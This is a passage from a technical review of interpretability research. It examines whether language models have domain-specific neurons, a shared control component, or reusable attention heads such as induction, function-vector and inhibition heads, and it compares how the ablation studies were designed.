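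Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, grouped features instead of neurons. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that learns to represent a model's activations as combinations of a few patterns from a large collection. They clustered the features by their responses to many tasks, trying 10 to 300 clusters. A combined score for the quality of the clusters and their descriptions was highest at 270 clusters.

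Many of these 270 "parcels" correspond to operations, such as analysing contradictions or retrieving key concepts, rather than topics. Such an operation could be useful in logic, social reasoning and reading comprehension, so it doesn't clearly belong to any one of Han and colleagues' four domains. Parcels in different models resembled each other more than chance would predict.

Sun and colleagues did test causal effects. Suppressing the parcels most strongly linked to a capability lowered the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated parcels did. However, they had established those links partly from the effects of interventions, so the test is less independent than it seems.

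### Why the studies disagree

The ablation studies differ in almost every choice that the researchers had to make:

| Study | Parameters (billions) | Units and how researchers selected them | Ablation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 24–123 | Feed-forward neurons, by estimated effect on the answer | Top 0.1%, values from the alternative prompt | Next word in minimal pairs |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues (reasoning) | 3–13 | Residual stream values, by difference in activity | Top 1%, zero | Multiple choice |
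| Jamaa and colleagues | 3–90 | Residual stream values, by difference in activity | Top 1%, zero | Multiple choice, answered with a letter |
| Armstrong and colleagues | 1.5–7 | Feed-forward neurons, by share of average activity | Top 2%, zero | Multiple choice for subjects, next token for languages |

Model size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Jamaa and colleagues included models with 70 to 90 billion parameters and still found no special role for the top units. Size could matter for the school subjects, which Armstrong and colleagues tested only in small models.

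The selection method is a more likely explanation for the difference. Han and colleagues look for neurons that change the answer, while the other studies look for units that are more active in one condition, and a unit's activity is a poor guide to its effect on the answer. The type of unit may also contribute. Every neuron in every earlier layer can write to the same value in the residual stream, so each value is likely to mix information about many domains.

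The ablation method probably matters too. When Han and colleagues ablated social neurons in one model by setting their activations to zero, accuracy on other social tasks fell by only 1.5 points. A drop of that size would change the answers to three or four of the 231 false-belief questions in one of Jamaa and colleagues' benchmarks. Jamaa and colleagues zeroed ten times as large a share of units, but they might still have missed a real effect.

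Task format affects which part of a model's processing a study can detect. To answer a MATH question, the model has to read it, recall a method, carry out several steps and produce the right letter. Damage to any of these lowers the score. Comparing the two prompts in a minimal pair cancels most of what they share and leaves the step that decides between two answers. A model could use separate neurons for the decisive steps in mathematics and social reasoning but the same neurons for much of the rest, in which case both sets of results would be correct.

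Longer lists of units also make the boundaries less clear, as Han and colleagues found when they ablated the top 5% of neurons. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that small sets of language units predicted people's brain activity during reading better than random units did, but the advantage was no longer significant when the sets contained 0.5% or 1% of a model's units.

School subjects are a different kind of domain from types of reasoning. Armstrong and colleagues' quantitative group contains physics and formal logic, which Han and colleagues place in separate domains. Biomedicine and the humanities may both depend mostly on recalling facts. The weak separation between these subject groups therefore doesn't directly test whether physical and formal reasoning use different neurons. The most informative experiment would apply each selection method to the same tasks in the same large model.

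### Removing a capability by deleting its units

If a capability has its own neurons, a developer could in principle remove it by setting them to zero. Languages are the most promising case. In the Mistral model, zeroing 2,293 neurons (0.5% of the total) raised the error on Chinese text by 6.09 nats. But the Chinese and Spanish neurons lie mostly in the final layers, which prepare the model's output, so the model may still understand Chinese after losing the ability to write it. Asking questions in Chinese and requiring answers in English would test this.

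Other deletions have larger side effects. Removing the code neurons would also remove much of the model's mathematical ability. Knowledge of a hazardous area of biology would be even harder to remove selectively, because even the most specialised biomedicine neurons are only weakly specific to that subject. A narrower topic might have more specialised neurons, but Armstrong and colleagues tested only four broad groups of subjects.

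The ablation results for reasoning don't provide a way to delete that ability from a model. Han and colleagues get their largest effects by inserting activations from a matched prompt with a different answer, and such a prompt isn't available for an arbitrary user question. When they set the same neurons to zero in one model, it lost some accuracy but kept most of its reasoning ability.

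## Is there a set of units that all demanding tasks share?

Han and colleagues matched the multiple-demand network, which responds to difficulty in tasks of every kind, to a single domain, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code). None of their 46 tasks resembles the digit-memory or Stroop tasks that helped neuroscientists show how general the network is. With these choices, the study could find a module for formal reasoning, and it found one. If that module worked like the multiple-demand network, disabling its neurons should also have lowered accuracy on hard questions about people and objects, but accuracy in the other domains fell by only 3.0 points on average.

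People with damage to the multiple-demand network struggle with difficult tasks but can usually still do simple ones, as Cook, Akarca and colleagues note in *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts* (2025). A counterpart in a language model should become more active as problems in any domain get harder, and removing it should reduce performance more on hard problems than on easy ones.

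Cook and colleagues found a pattern like this in a small network that isn't a language model. In each of its three layers, a router divides the work between a recurrent network of 32 units, a smaller one of 16 units and a shortcut that does no computation. They trained it on 82 short decision tasks and penalised it for using the larger parts. The penalty was the average over time of

$$\sum_j w_j s_j^2$$

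where $w_j$ is the weight the router gives to part $j$ and $s_j$ is that part's number of units. Relying entirely on the 32-unit part therefore costs 1,024 per time step, the 16-unit part costs 256 and the shortcut costs nothing. The penalty was weaker for tasks that the network still did badly, and training sometimes switched off parts with low weights.

The trained network used its larger parts more for tasks that an ordinary recurrent network took longer to learn. Without the 32-unit parts, it still did the simplest tasks well but got much worse at difficult ones. A version trained without the penalty or the switching-off showed no link between task difficulty and use of the larger parts, and removing its 32-unit parts reduced its performance on all tasks to near chance. Standard transformers have no comparable penalty, so there is no strong reason to expect them to reserve some units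 for hard problems, though they might do so for other reasons.

### Neurons that several domains share

Han and colleagues call a neuron "shared" if it is among the top neurons for two or more domains. With 46 lists of top neurons, a neuron can easily meet this definition by chance. If the lists in a model the size of Mistral-Small-24B were random, roughly 1,000 of its 1.3 million neurons would appear on lists from at least two domains, but there would be only about a 2% chance that even one would appear on lists from all four. Neurons on lists from all four domains would be much better candidates for a general component, but the "shared" category mixes them with neurons that serve two domains.

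The overlap figures give a better idea of how large a general component could be. For each pair of tasks, Han and colleagues averaged the overlap over the models that could do both. The 3.0% figure is the average of these values for the 745 pairs of tasks from different domains. The table compares this figure, and those for shorter and longer lists, with the overlap between random lists:

| Neurons selected for each task | Overlap across domains | Expected by chance | Ratio |
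|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 2.4% | 0.025% | 96 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 60 |
| Top 1% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 9 |
| Top 5% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 4 |

Relative to chance, the excess is largest among the most important neurons. A small control component could produce this pattern, but so could a few neurons that influence every output.

Few of these neurons can serve every task. A neuron that all tasks need must be on every task's list, so the tasks that overlap least limit the size of a common core. Language tasks overlap with other tasks by 1.0% on average, which means that two lists of 1,311 neurons share about 26. A core that included language could therefore have at most about 26 neurons at this threshold.

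The set of units shared by the three kinds of reasoning, leaving out language, could be somewhat larger. If language overlaps equally with the other three domains, the published averages imply an overlap of about 5.6% between formal and physical reasoning, 6.0% between physical and social reasoning, and 2.5% between formal and social reasoning. The 2.5% overlap is about 64 neurons, and any units shared by all three must be among them. More than half of the units that physical reasoning shares with either formal or social reasoning are therefore specific to that pair. Similar prompt layouts could explain some of the overlap specific to physical and social tasks.

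These limits apply only to neurons with a large measured effect. A general component whose neurons each contribute a little to every task could be much larger, and the top 5% lists do not rule one out.

### What minimal pairs miss

Some control neurons might not appear on any of the lists, because Han and colleagues kept length, format and general complexity the same within each minimal pair. This makes the comparison clean, but it also removes differences in complexity, which the multiple-demand network responds to.

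Suppose one neuron, with activation $e$, carries the evidence for "101" over "102", and a second neuron, with activation $c$, controls how strongly the model applies that evidence. The model's preference for "101" over "102" is then $M = ce$.

| Prompt | Evidence $e$ | Control $c$ | Preference $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 + 15 = | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 86 + 16 = | −1 | 4 | −4 |

The evidence neuron's attribution (difference in activation times gradient) is $(1-(-1))\times 4 = 8$, which is the entire difference between the two preferences. The control neuron's attribution is $(4-4)\times 1 = 0$. But setting the control neuron to zero would make $M$ zero for both prompts, leaving the model at chance. Counterfactual ablation can't reveal the neuron's role either, because it replaces an activation of 4 with another 4.

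In a real model, the control neuron's activation would probably differ slightly between the prompts. But the researchers add up the scores over all of a task's pairs, typically about 1,000, so small differences in random directions would mostly cancel.

Six of the 46 tasks partly avoid this problem because their pairs change the instruction. A sorting task switches between ascending and descending order, three logic tasks switch between asking which statement is right and which is wrong, and two physical tasks swap words such as "easier" and "harder". A neuron that encodes which of the two opposite choices is required could score highly in all six. Comparing the neuron lists for only these tasks would be an easy test for control neurons shared by formal and physical reasoning, although it would still miss neurons that are equally active under both instructions.

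Han and colleagues also scored only feed-forward neurons, although attribution patching works for attention heads too. Mistral-Small-24B has just 1,280 heads, and they are an obvious place to look for a component that selects what a task needs.

### A contrast that could find them

To find units that respond to difficulty, researchers would have to compare activations on hard and easy problems in several domains. If the invented control neuron has an activation of 4 for hard sums and 1 for easy ones, the difference is 3, whatever the answers are. The researchers would then keep only the units whose differences rank highly in every domain. By chance, about 8 of 1.3 million neurons would be in the top 5% in each of four domains.

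Finding units that all demanding tasks share requires comparing hard and easy problems in more than one domain. Earlier localizer studies compared only hard and easy sums, with mixed results, and the units they found may just respond to large numbers. Even across domains, hard problems tend to have longer prompts and less certain answers from the model, so a unit's activation could reflect length or uncertainty rather than control. A good check would be to select units using three domains and ablate them in the fourth. If the units support control across domains, accuracy should fall more on hard problems than on easy ones.

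### A small subspace for logic

Kean and Boix-Adsera started from logical inference and asked whether it depends on anything that memory, cognitive control and arithmetic also need. Their models judged whether short arguments with two premises and a conclusion were valid. In one example, the premises are that a desk is pink if it is cool, and that the desk is pink. The conclusion is that the desk is cool. The correct response is "2", for invalid, because the desk could be pink for another reason. The 10,720 arguments include valid and invalid forms, 14 ways of phrasing them, and versions with made-up words.

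Their minimal viable subspace method looks for the fewest directions in the residual stream that are enough for a task. At one layer, it replaces the residual stream $h$ at every token position with

$$h \mapsto \mu + UU^{\top}(h-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average residual stream over unrelated text. The $k$ columns of $U$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and $k$ is the rank of the subspace. The formula keeps the variation along these vectors and removes the rest.

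For example, suppose the stream has only two numbers, $h-\mu$ is (2, 1) and the subspace is the single direction (0.6, 0.8). The component of $h-\mu$ along that direction is $0.6\times2+0.8\times1=2$, so the projection keeps (1.2, 1.6) and removes (0.8, −0.6). To ablate the subspace instead, the researchers remove (1.2, 1.6) and keep (0.8, −0.6).

Gradient descent adjusts $U$, with the model's weights frozen, until the model with the projection gives nearly the same next-token probabilities on logic prompts as the intact model. This doesn't require the correct answers. Kean and Boix-Adsera repeated the search for different ranks at 15 depths in each model. The search can miss a smaller solution, so the rank it finds is an upper bound. In Qwen3-8B, the search stalled at layers 6 to 14, where one coordinate carried 99.98% of the variance, until the researchers fixed some coordinates in advance.

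The rank needed for logic generally falls with depth. Two directions out of 4,096 are enough at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, and one out of 3,840 is enough at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B. The logic figures in the table are averages over the two models on three sets of test arguments (new content, new phrasings and made-up words). The intact models scored 97% to 99% on these sets.

| Task | Logic subspace removed | Only logic subspace kept |
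|---|---|---|
| Logic | 50–51% (chance is 50%) | 96–99% |
| Factual questions, word recall, Stroop, one-digit multiplication | Little or no change | At or below chance |
| Multi-step deduction with invented categories | Impaired | Impaired |

Removing the subspace also barely changed the models' predictions for ordinary text, while keeping only the subspace changed them greatly.

If logic depended on a general resource located in these directions, removing them should have harmed the other demanding tasks too. The result counts against such a resource, but most of the control tasks were too easy to settle the question. Both models scored 100% on word recall and at ceiling on one-digit multiplication, and damage to the brain's multiple-demand network usually spares easy tasks. The harder controls didn't help much, because the intact Qwen model scored only 50% on two-digit multiplication and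 54% on matrix puzzles, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the directions did impair multi-step deduction, but that task requires logic, so the impairment doesn't show whether the subspace matters for demanding tasks in general.

The Stroop task may also involve little conflict for a language model. People find it hard because they read the word automatically while trying to name the ink colour. In this version, the prompt gives both the word and the ink colour as text, as in "The word 'RED' is printed in red ink", and the model only has to pick out the second colour.

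### Does the subspace carry the reasoning or only the verdict?

An argument is either valid or invalid, so one number can represent its validity. The directions that Kean and Boix-Adsera found might hold only the result of reasoning done in earlier layers. If so, removing them would erase the result but leave that reasoning intact.

This is the more likely interpretation for Qwen. A probe could detect an argument's validity almost perfectly by layer 21, one layer before the chosen subspace, and within that subspace a straight line separates valid from invalid arguments. The evidence for Gemma is less clear. Its chosen layer comes three layers before probes reach near-perfect accuracy, and a rank-2 subspace one layer later groups arguments by logical form.

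The projection also keeps one or two numbers per token position. An 80-token prompt therefore gives Gemma's later layers at least 80 numbers, which they could combine to work out the verdict. A simple test would be to keep the subspace only at the last position. If accuracy stayed high, the verdict must already have been present at that position.

Kean and Boix-Adsera tested a simpler version of the objection, that the subspace only carries the choice between the labels "1" and "2". They asked the same two-option factual questions with the labels 1 and 2 or the labels A and B. The intact models' accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points between the formats. The objection holds in the last layer they tested in Qwen, where removing the logic subspace reduced accuracy to 0% with the labels 1 and 2 but had no effect with A and B. (The score can fall below 50% because any response other than the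 two labels counts as wrong.) In Gemma's last tested layer, the contrast was smaller and accuracy fell somewhat in all formats. In the middle layers, removing the subspace had little effect on accuracy on the factual questions even with the labels 1 and 2, so the subspace there doesn't seem to carry the choice between those labels in general.

These controls don't separate the verdict from the reasoning, because a factual question involves no verdict about validity. They also may not fully rule out an effect of the labels. Each intervention acts at a single layer, and later layers can write along the same directions again. When the researchers kept only two logic directions in Qwen, performance first recovered at layer 26 for telling sentences from nonsense and at layer 30 for word recall. The model may determine those answers after layer 22, in which case removing the directions at that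 layer wouldn't impair these tasks even if they use the same directions later. The logic prompts also always used "1" for valid. Swapping the labels, or removing the directions from every layer after 22, would show how much the result depends on these choices.

The safest conclusion is that, at this depth, the outcome of a logical inference lies along directions that the other tested tasks don't yet need. Earlier layers could still have used a general component to compute it. Kean and Boix-Adsera propose finding minimal subspaces for many other tasks and comparing them. If logic, word recall and a harder version of Stroop all depended on some shared directions, those directions would be a better candidate for a multiple-demand system than any neurons identified so far.

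### Arithmetic against stories

AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, report a multiple-demand network in a model called Topo-Omni. They started from a version of Qwen with 3 billion parameters that accepts video, sound and text. They gave every unit a position on a two-dimensional sheet, then trained the model further so that nearby units would respond alike. The extra term in the training objective is

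$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spatial}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-\mathrm{corr}(\{r_{ij}\},\{d_{ij}\})\right)$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between the activities of units $i$ and $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is their proximity, equal to 1 divided by 1 plus the distance between them. Two units at distance 1 have a proximity of 0.5, and two units at distance 9 have a proximity of 0.1. The term is lowest when the units that respond most alike are also the closest together. Another term kept the model's answers close to those of the original, and its score on a test that combines images, sound and text stayed at about 44%.

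The researchers then used localizers from brain imaging. To find a multiple-demand network, they compared units' responses to arithmetic problems with their responses to questions about false beliefs and outdated photographs. This contrast picked out 586 units, whose responses to the two conditions differed by about half a standard deviation ($d'$ = 0.54). The difference was 1.39 for the language contrast and 0.15 for the theory of mind contrast.

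Comparing responses to arithmetic and stories is a reasonable shortcut for finding domain-general regions in the brain, because other experiments have shown that the regions it finds also respond to difficulty in many other tasks. Nobody has shown this for the 586 units, and a unit that responds to digits would pass the test just as well as one that responds to difficulty. The units' positions on the sheet aren't evidence that they respond to difficulty either, because training pushes any units with similar responses together.

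The study's causal evidence concerns vision. When AlKhamissi and colleagues suppressed the 10% of units most selective for faces in the part of the model that processes images, the model almost completely lost the ability to identify faces but could still mostly recognise bodies, scenes and objects. Han and colleagues point out that the study did not test whether the units for different kinds of reasoning overlap, or whether reasoning depends on them. Suppressing the 586 units during hard and easy problems in several domains would test whether demanding tasks in those domains depend on the same units.

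*Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) links model units to brain networks without using any tasks. The researchers used brain scans of 59 people listening to a single story. They summarised the activity of units in BERT (an early language model) and three generations of Llama as 64 patterns over the course of the story, then used these patterns to predict activity across the brain. The brain areas linked to the patterns often included working-memory and fronto-parietal networks, which have much in common with the multiple-demand network. But the study did not compare easier and harder versions of a task, and most of the story's properties change together. A group of units that tracks changes of scene could therefore predict activity in those networks without performing any of the same functions.

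## Which attention heads and neurons are reused across unrelated tasks?

Researchers have mostly looked for general-purpose attention heads by choosing an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the text, and scoring how strongly each head performs it. A high score doesn't show that unrelated tasks need the head or that the head contributes to cognitive control.

### Copying from earlier text

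*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads as attention heads that continue repeated patterns: if B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head predicts B. This takes two heads in different layers. For example, a story might mention "Ada Quill" and later repeat "Ada". A head in the earlier layer has copied each token's identity to the next position, so the position of "Quill" also holds the information that "Ada" came before it. At the second "Ada", the induction head uses this information to attend to "Quill" and raises its probability as the next token.

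Induction heads work on any tokens, including random ones. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, test for them by showing the model a string of 50 random tokens twice. A head's score is the share of its attention, during the second copy, that goes to the token that followed the current one in the first copy.

Retrieval heads copy a requested item out of a long text. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence (the "needle") in 1,000 to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked the model about it. A head gets credit for a token if the model outputs that token while the head attends most strongly to it inside the needle. A head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9. Only about 3% to 6% of heads had an average score above 0.1.

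Disabling the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's score on new needles to below 50%. Disabling random heads had a much weaker effect. Disabling the retrieval heads also hurt performance on tasks that hadn't been used to find them. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters got worse at answering questions about news articles and at reasoning step by step, which requires it to refer back to the question and its own earlier steps. When the model answered the same benchmark questions without writing out any steps, losing the heads made little difference. Many tasks therefore need these heads, but only when the answer depends on something in the text. The score used to identify retrieval heads may also miss some relevant ones, because it counts only literal copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out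 that a head could instead retrieve material that the model then paraphrases.

### A code for the task

A few-shot prompt gives some examples of a task and then a new case, as in "hot: cold, tall: short, up:". The right continuation is "down", which appears nowhere in the prompt. At the final colon, an induction head attends to the tokens that follow earlier colons, "cold" and "short", and raises the probability of both wrong answers.

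Function-vector heads also attend mainly to "cold" and "short", but they write a compact code for the task into the residual stream (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*). In this example, the code would mean roughly "give the opposite". Later layers combine it with "up" and produce "down".

To find the heads, Todd and colleagues first recorded each head's average output over many correct prompts for a task. They then shuffled the example answers ("hot: short, tall: cold, up:"), so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. Finally, they replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts and measured the change in the probability of the right answer $y$:

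$$\text{effect}(a)=P(y\mid \text{shuffled prompt},\,a:=\bar{a})-P(y\mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

If the probability of "down" rises from 5% to 20%, the head's effect is 0.15. The researchers averaged each head's effect over many tasks and kept the 10 heads with the largest averages, out of 448 in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. A task's function vector is the sum of these 10 heads' average outputs on that task.

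They tested the vectors by adding them to the residual stream about a third of the way through each model. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation into French. The averages include only questions that the model answers correctly when it sees ten proper examples.

| Model | No examples | With vector | Shuffled examples | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
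| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vector works better with shuffled examples than with none, so it doesn't supply everything the model needs. Shuffled examples still show the format and the kind of answer expected. Adding the vector in late layers has much less effect, so it seems to trigger later computations instead of performing the task itself. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors tend to work only if researchers extract them at the colons where the model has to answer.

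### Which of these heads matter most?

Researchers long considered induction heads the main mechanism for learning from examples in a prompt. Yin and Steinhardt tested this view in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, comparing the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven models the two sets had no heads in common, and in the others 5% to 15% of the induction heads were also function-vector heads. But the two scores are correlated, and a typical function-vector head has a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads.

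That correlation had misled earlier studies. Removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy mostly because some of them were also function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads lowered accuracy no more than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered it a lot. Induction heads matter more for another measure, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

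Yin and Steinhardt's study also gives the best evidence that function-vector heads are general. Todd and colleagues selected heads by their average effect over many tasks, which favours general heads. Yin and Steinhardt selected heads using 26 tasks, then measured how much ablating them hurt performance on 19 others. But all the tasks share the few-shot format, so the heads might be specific to learning from examples.

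In the seven models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, and no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. They could test this by removing induction heads during training.

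More recent work suggests that function-vector heads are not a single, well-defined group. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found that some candidate heads in three small models support the correct answer while others suppress it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. A head that suppresses the right answer in one task can support it in another, so two tasks can share a head without using it for the same purpose. Which heads are identified also depends on the selection method. For one task in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), two methods each chose ten heads and had only two in common, yet the best vector from each set scored 0.40.

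### Two tasks with nearly the same circuit

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the circuits for two tasks in GPT2-Medium, which has 384 attention heads. One task is to complete sentences like "Anna and Ben went home. Ben gave a ring to". The other is to name the colour of one object after reading a description of three coloured objects on a table.

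Both circuits work in three stages. Early heads detect a repeated word ("Ben", or the object named in the question). Middle-layer heads then influence where later "mover" heads attend, and the mover heads copy a word into the answer. The middle stage differs between the tasks. In the names task, inhibition heads direct the mover heads away from the repeated name, while in the colours task other heads direct them towards the right object. Of the 32 heads in the two circuits combined, 25 (78%) are in both.

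The model always gave the right name but gave the right colour only 49.6% of the time, usually because it picked another object's colour. The inhibition heads were active in this task too, but they attended to all the colours. Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads, and one head that lowers the probability of whatever it attends to, to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7% with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads then paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the names circuit. This is good evidence that the same components can serve both tasks. However, the researchers had to know the right answer to choose which colours to suppress, so the intervention doesn't show that the model could have chosen them itself.

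The 78% figure probably overstates how much unrelated tasks share, because Merullo and colleagues chose the colours task for seeming to need a similar strategy to the names task. The names circuit contained only 3 of the 18 components the model used to complete a range of years, and 4 of the 16 it used to name a country's capital. In GPT2-Large, five of the ten most important heads for names were also among the top ten for colours. In the still larger GPT2-XL, none were, yet four of the top heads for names also acted as mover heads in the colours task. A large model may have many heads that do the same job and rely on different ones for different tasks.

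Studies with more tasks also find partial reuse:

- *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. All six shared 17 components, but 14 were entire feed-forward blocks, in which different tasks may use different neurons. Only three were attention heads. One of those mostly attends to the start of the text, which often means that a head is idle, while the other two attend to relevant words in every task.
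- *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) looked for heads that make a model favour words from its prompt. Searches with different kinds of relation found different sets of heads, but the sets contained a common component whose effect carried over from one kind to another.
- *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) studied heads that represent the current task. On average, 73% of a task's heads were the same whether the prompt gave instructions or examples. Similar tasks also shared many heads, but unrelated tasks often used different ones.

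Even when two tasks share heads, what the heads contribute may be unclear. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found partial reuse between symbolic and ordinary-language versions of a task. Both versions required a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads might weigh the evidence or only produce that answer.

### Heads that represent roles instead of words

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama3-70B on patterns made from random tokens, so the words themselves were irrelevant. After seeing two examples of a pattern, such as ABA ("fox lamp fox") or ABB ("lamp fox fox"), the model completed a third correctly 95% of the time.

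The researchers describe three stages. Symbol abstraction heads in early layers compare the tokens within each example and represent the last one by its role (A or B). Symbolic induction heads in middle layers use those roles to predict the role of the missing token. Retrieval heads in later layers then find the token with that role in the incomplete example. (They share a name with Wu and colleagues' heads, but Yang and colleagues identified them by a different test.)

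To test whether attention heads carry words or roles, the researchers used two prompts with the same answer, "rain". The first gives ABA examples and ends with "rain desk", while the second gives ABB examples and ends with "desk rain". They copied the activity of individual heads from the second prompt into the first. If a head carries the word "rain", the answer should not change. If it carries the role B, the model should answer "desk", which has that role in the first prompt. Copying some heads' activity did push the model towards "desk", in the layers and positions that the three-stage account predicts. Removing the top heads of any of the three types quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to almost zero.

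The outputs of the first two types of head also contain some information about the particular tokens, so the representations are not purely abstract. The mechanism doesn't seem to require training on ordinary language. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that transformers trained from scratch on this kind of task also develop symbol abstraction heads.

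Yang and colleagues found that scores for symbolic induction heads had almost no correlation with scores for ordinary induction heads ($r$ = 0.13), but a strong one with function-vector scores ($r$ = 0.82). They conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because they calculated both scores on the same ABA and ABB prompts, and two measures of a head's effect on one task should agree fairly well. Showing that the heads are general would require identifying them with these prompts and then removing them during other tasks, such as antonyms or translation.

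### Neurons that change confidence but not the answer

Some neurons in a model's last layer affect almost every prediction without favouring any word. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain how these "entropy neurons" work in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. Each one adds a large vector to the residual stream, but along directions that barely affect next-token scores. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions out of 768.

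The neuron acts through a rescaling step called LayerNorm, which divides the stream by the spread of its values just before the model computes the scores. By increasing that spread, the neuron shrinks all the scores by the same factor, which makes the model less confident without changing the ranking. Suppose three words have scores of 4, 2 and 0, which give them probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. If the neuron doubles the spread, the scores halve to 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%.

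*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) confirmed this explanation in versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm, where removing the neurons had almost no effect on prediction error. In the original GPT-2 Medium, removing the top three neurons made the output over 3% less spread out but changed the error by only 0.1%.

Entropy neurons also interact with induction heads. When a text repeats itself, GPT-2 Small assigns very high probability to the next token, and one entropy neuron becomes more active and limits that confidence. Disabling three induction heads returned the neuron's activity to near normal. Stolfo and colleagues interpret this as hedging, which raises the loss slightly when the model is right and lowers it a lot when the model is confidently wrong. They also found neurons that move predictions towards or away from each word's overall frequency.

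This neuron scales the evidence for every answer, like the invented control neuron in the discussion of minimal pairs. Attribution patching would tend to miss it for the same reason.

Entropy neurons have a limited role, however. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so these neurons can't explain why the two differ in confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) also distinguishes adjusting the output, as these neurons do, from estimating how likely an answer is to be right.

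### Reusable operations and controllers

A reusable operation performs the same function in many tasks, while a controller determines which operation the model performs. Induction heads, mover heads and Wu and colleagues' retrieval heads are reusable operations, comparable to the shared memories that Driscoll and colleagues found in small recurrent networks. Entropy neurons are also general, but they adjust the result of whatever operation the model has performed.

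To identify a controller, researchers can change the candidate part's activity while keeping the input the same and see whether the model performs a different operation. Function vectors have this effect. With the antonym vector, GPT-J continues "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of the word 67.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% without the vector. A different vector makes the model translate a word instead. This is better evidence for control than any overlap between lists of important units, because it shows that the vector changes which operation the model performs and doesn't only affect accuracy.

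But function-vector heads may only pass on information about the task after other parts of the model have identified it. Todd and colleagues chose the task and supplied its vector in their experiments. In normal use, the model has to identify the task from the examples, and the experiments don't show whether function-vector heads do this. The tasks are also simple, and most need only a one-word answer, so they don't test whether the same heads select operations in a long arithmetic problem or in reasoning about someone's motives.

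Inhibition heads suppress competitors, which is the other half of cognitive control. They depend on earlier heads to identify what to suppress, and in the colours task their signal was too imprecise to help.

One attention head can direct another, so a transformer may not need a separate controller. Where a head attends depends on how a vector called a query compares with every earlier position, and earlier layers determine what the query contains. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) describes heads that pick out list items that meet a condition. Copying a query from one prompt into another made the heads apply the first prompt's condition to the new list, even when the list was in a different format or language. The filtering operation is therefore reusable, and the query determines what it selects. These heads did not have this role when the condition concerned sounds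 or letter counts.

One could test for a more general controller by removing function-vector heads while a model solves problems from Han and colleagues' four domains, with the task stated in words. A model that loses its controller should often perform a different task competently, such as translating a word when the prompt asks for its opposite, whereas a model that loses an operation should attempt the right task and do it badly.

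## How do language models hold and select items in working memory?

A language model with retrieval heads can copy a sentence out of tens of thousands of tokens, yet many models do badly on 24-letter sequences in the N-back task, a standard test of human working memory. In this task, people see one letter at a time and report whether it matches the letter N positions earlier. If N is 2 and the letters are K, S, M, K, the correct answer for the final K is "no match", because the letter two positions back is S. The first K, three positions back, is what psychologists call a lure, a letter that matches the current one but at the wrong distance. People who answer "match" here have remembered the K but confused its position.

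A transformer can still look up all the earlier letters, which a person can no longer see, so its errors must come from how it retrieves or uses the letters rather than from losing them.

### Two explanations for the same error

An attention head scores each earlier position by how well its key vector matches the current query. A function called softmax turns the scores $s_j$ into weights that add up to 1:

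$$a_j=\frac{e^{s_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

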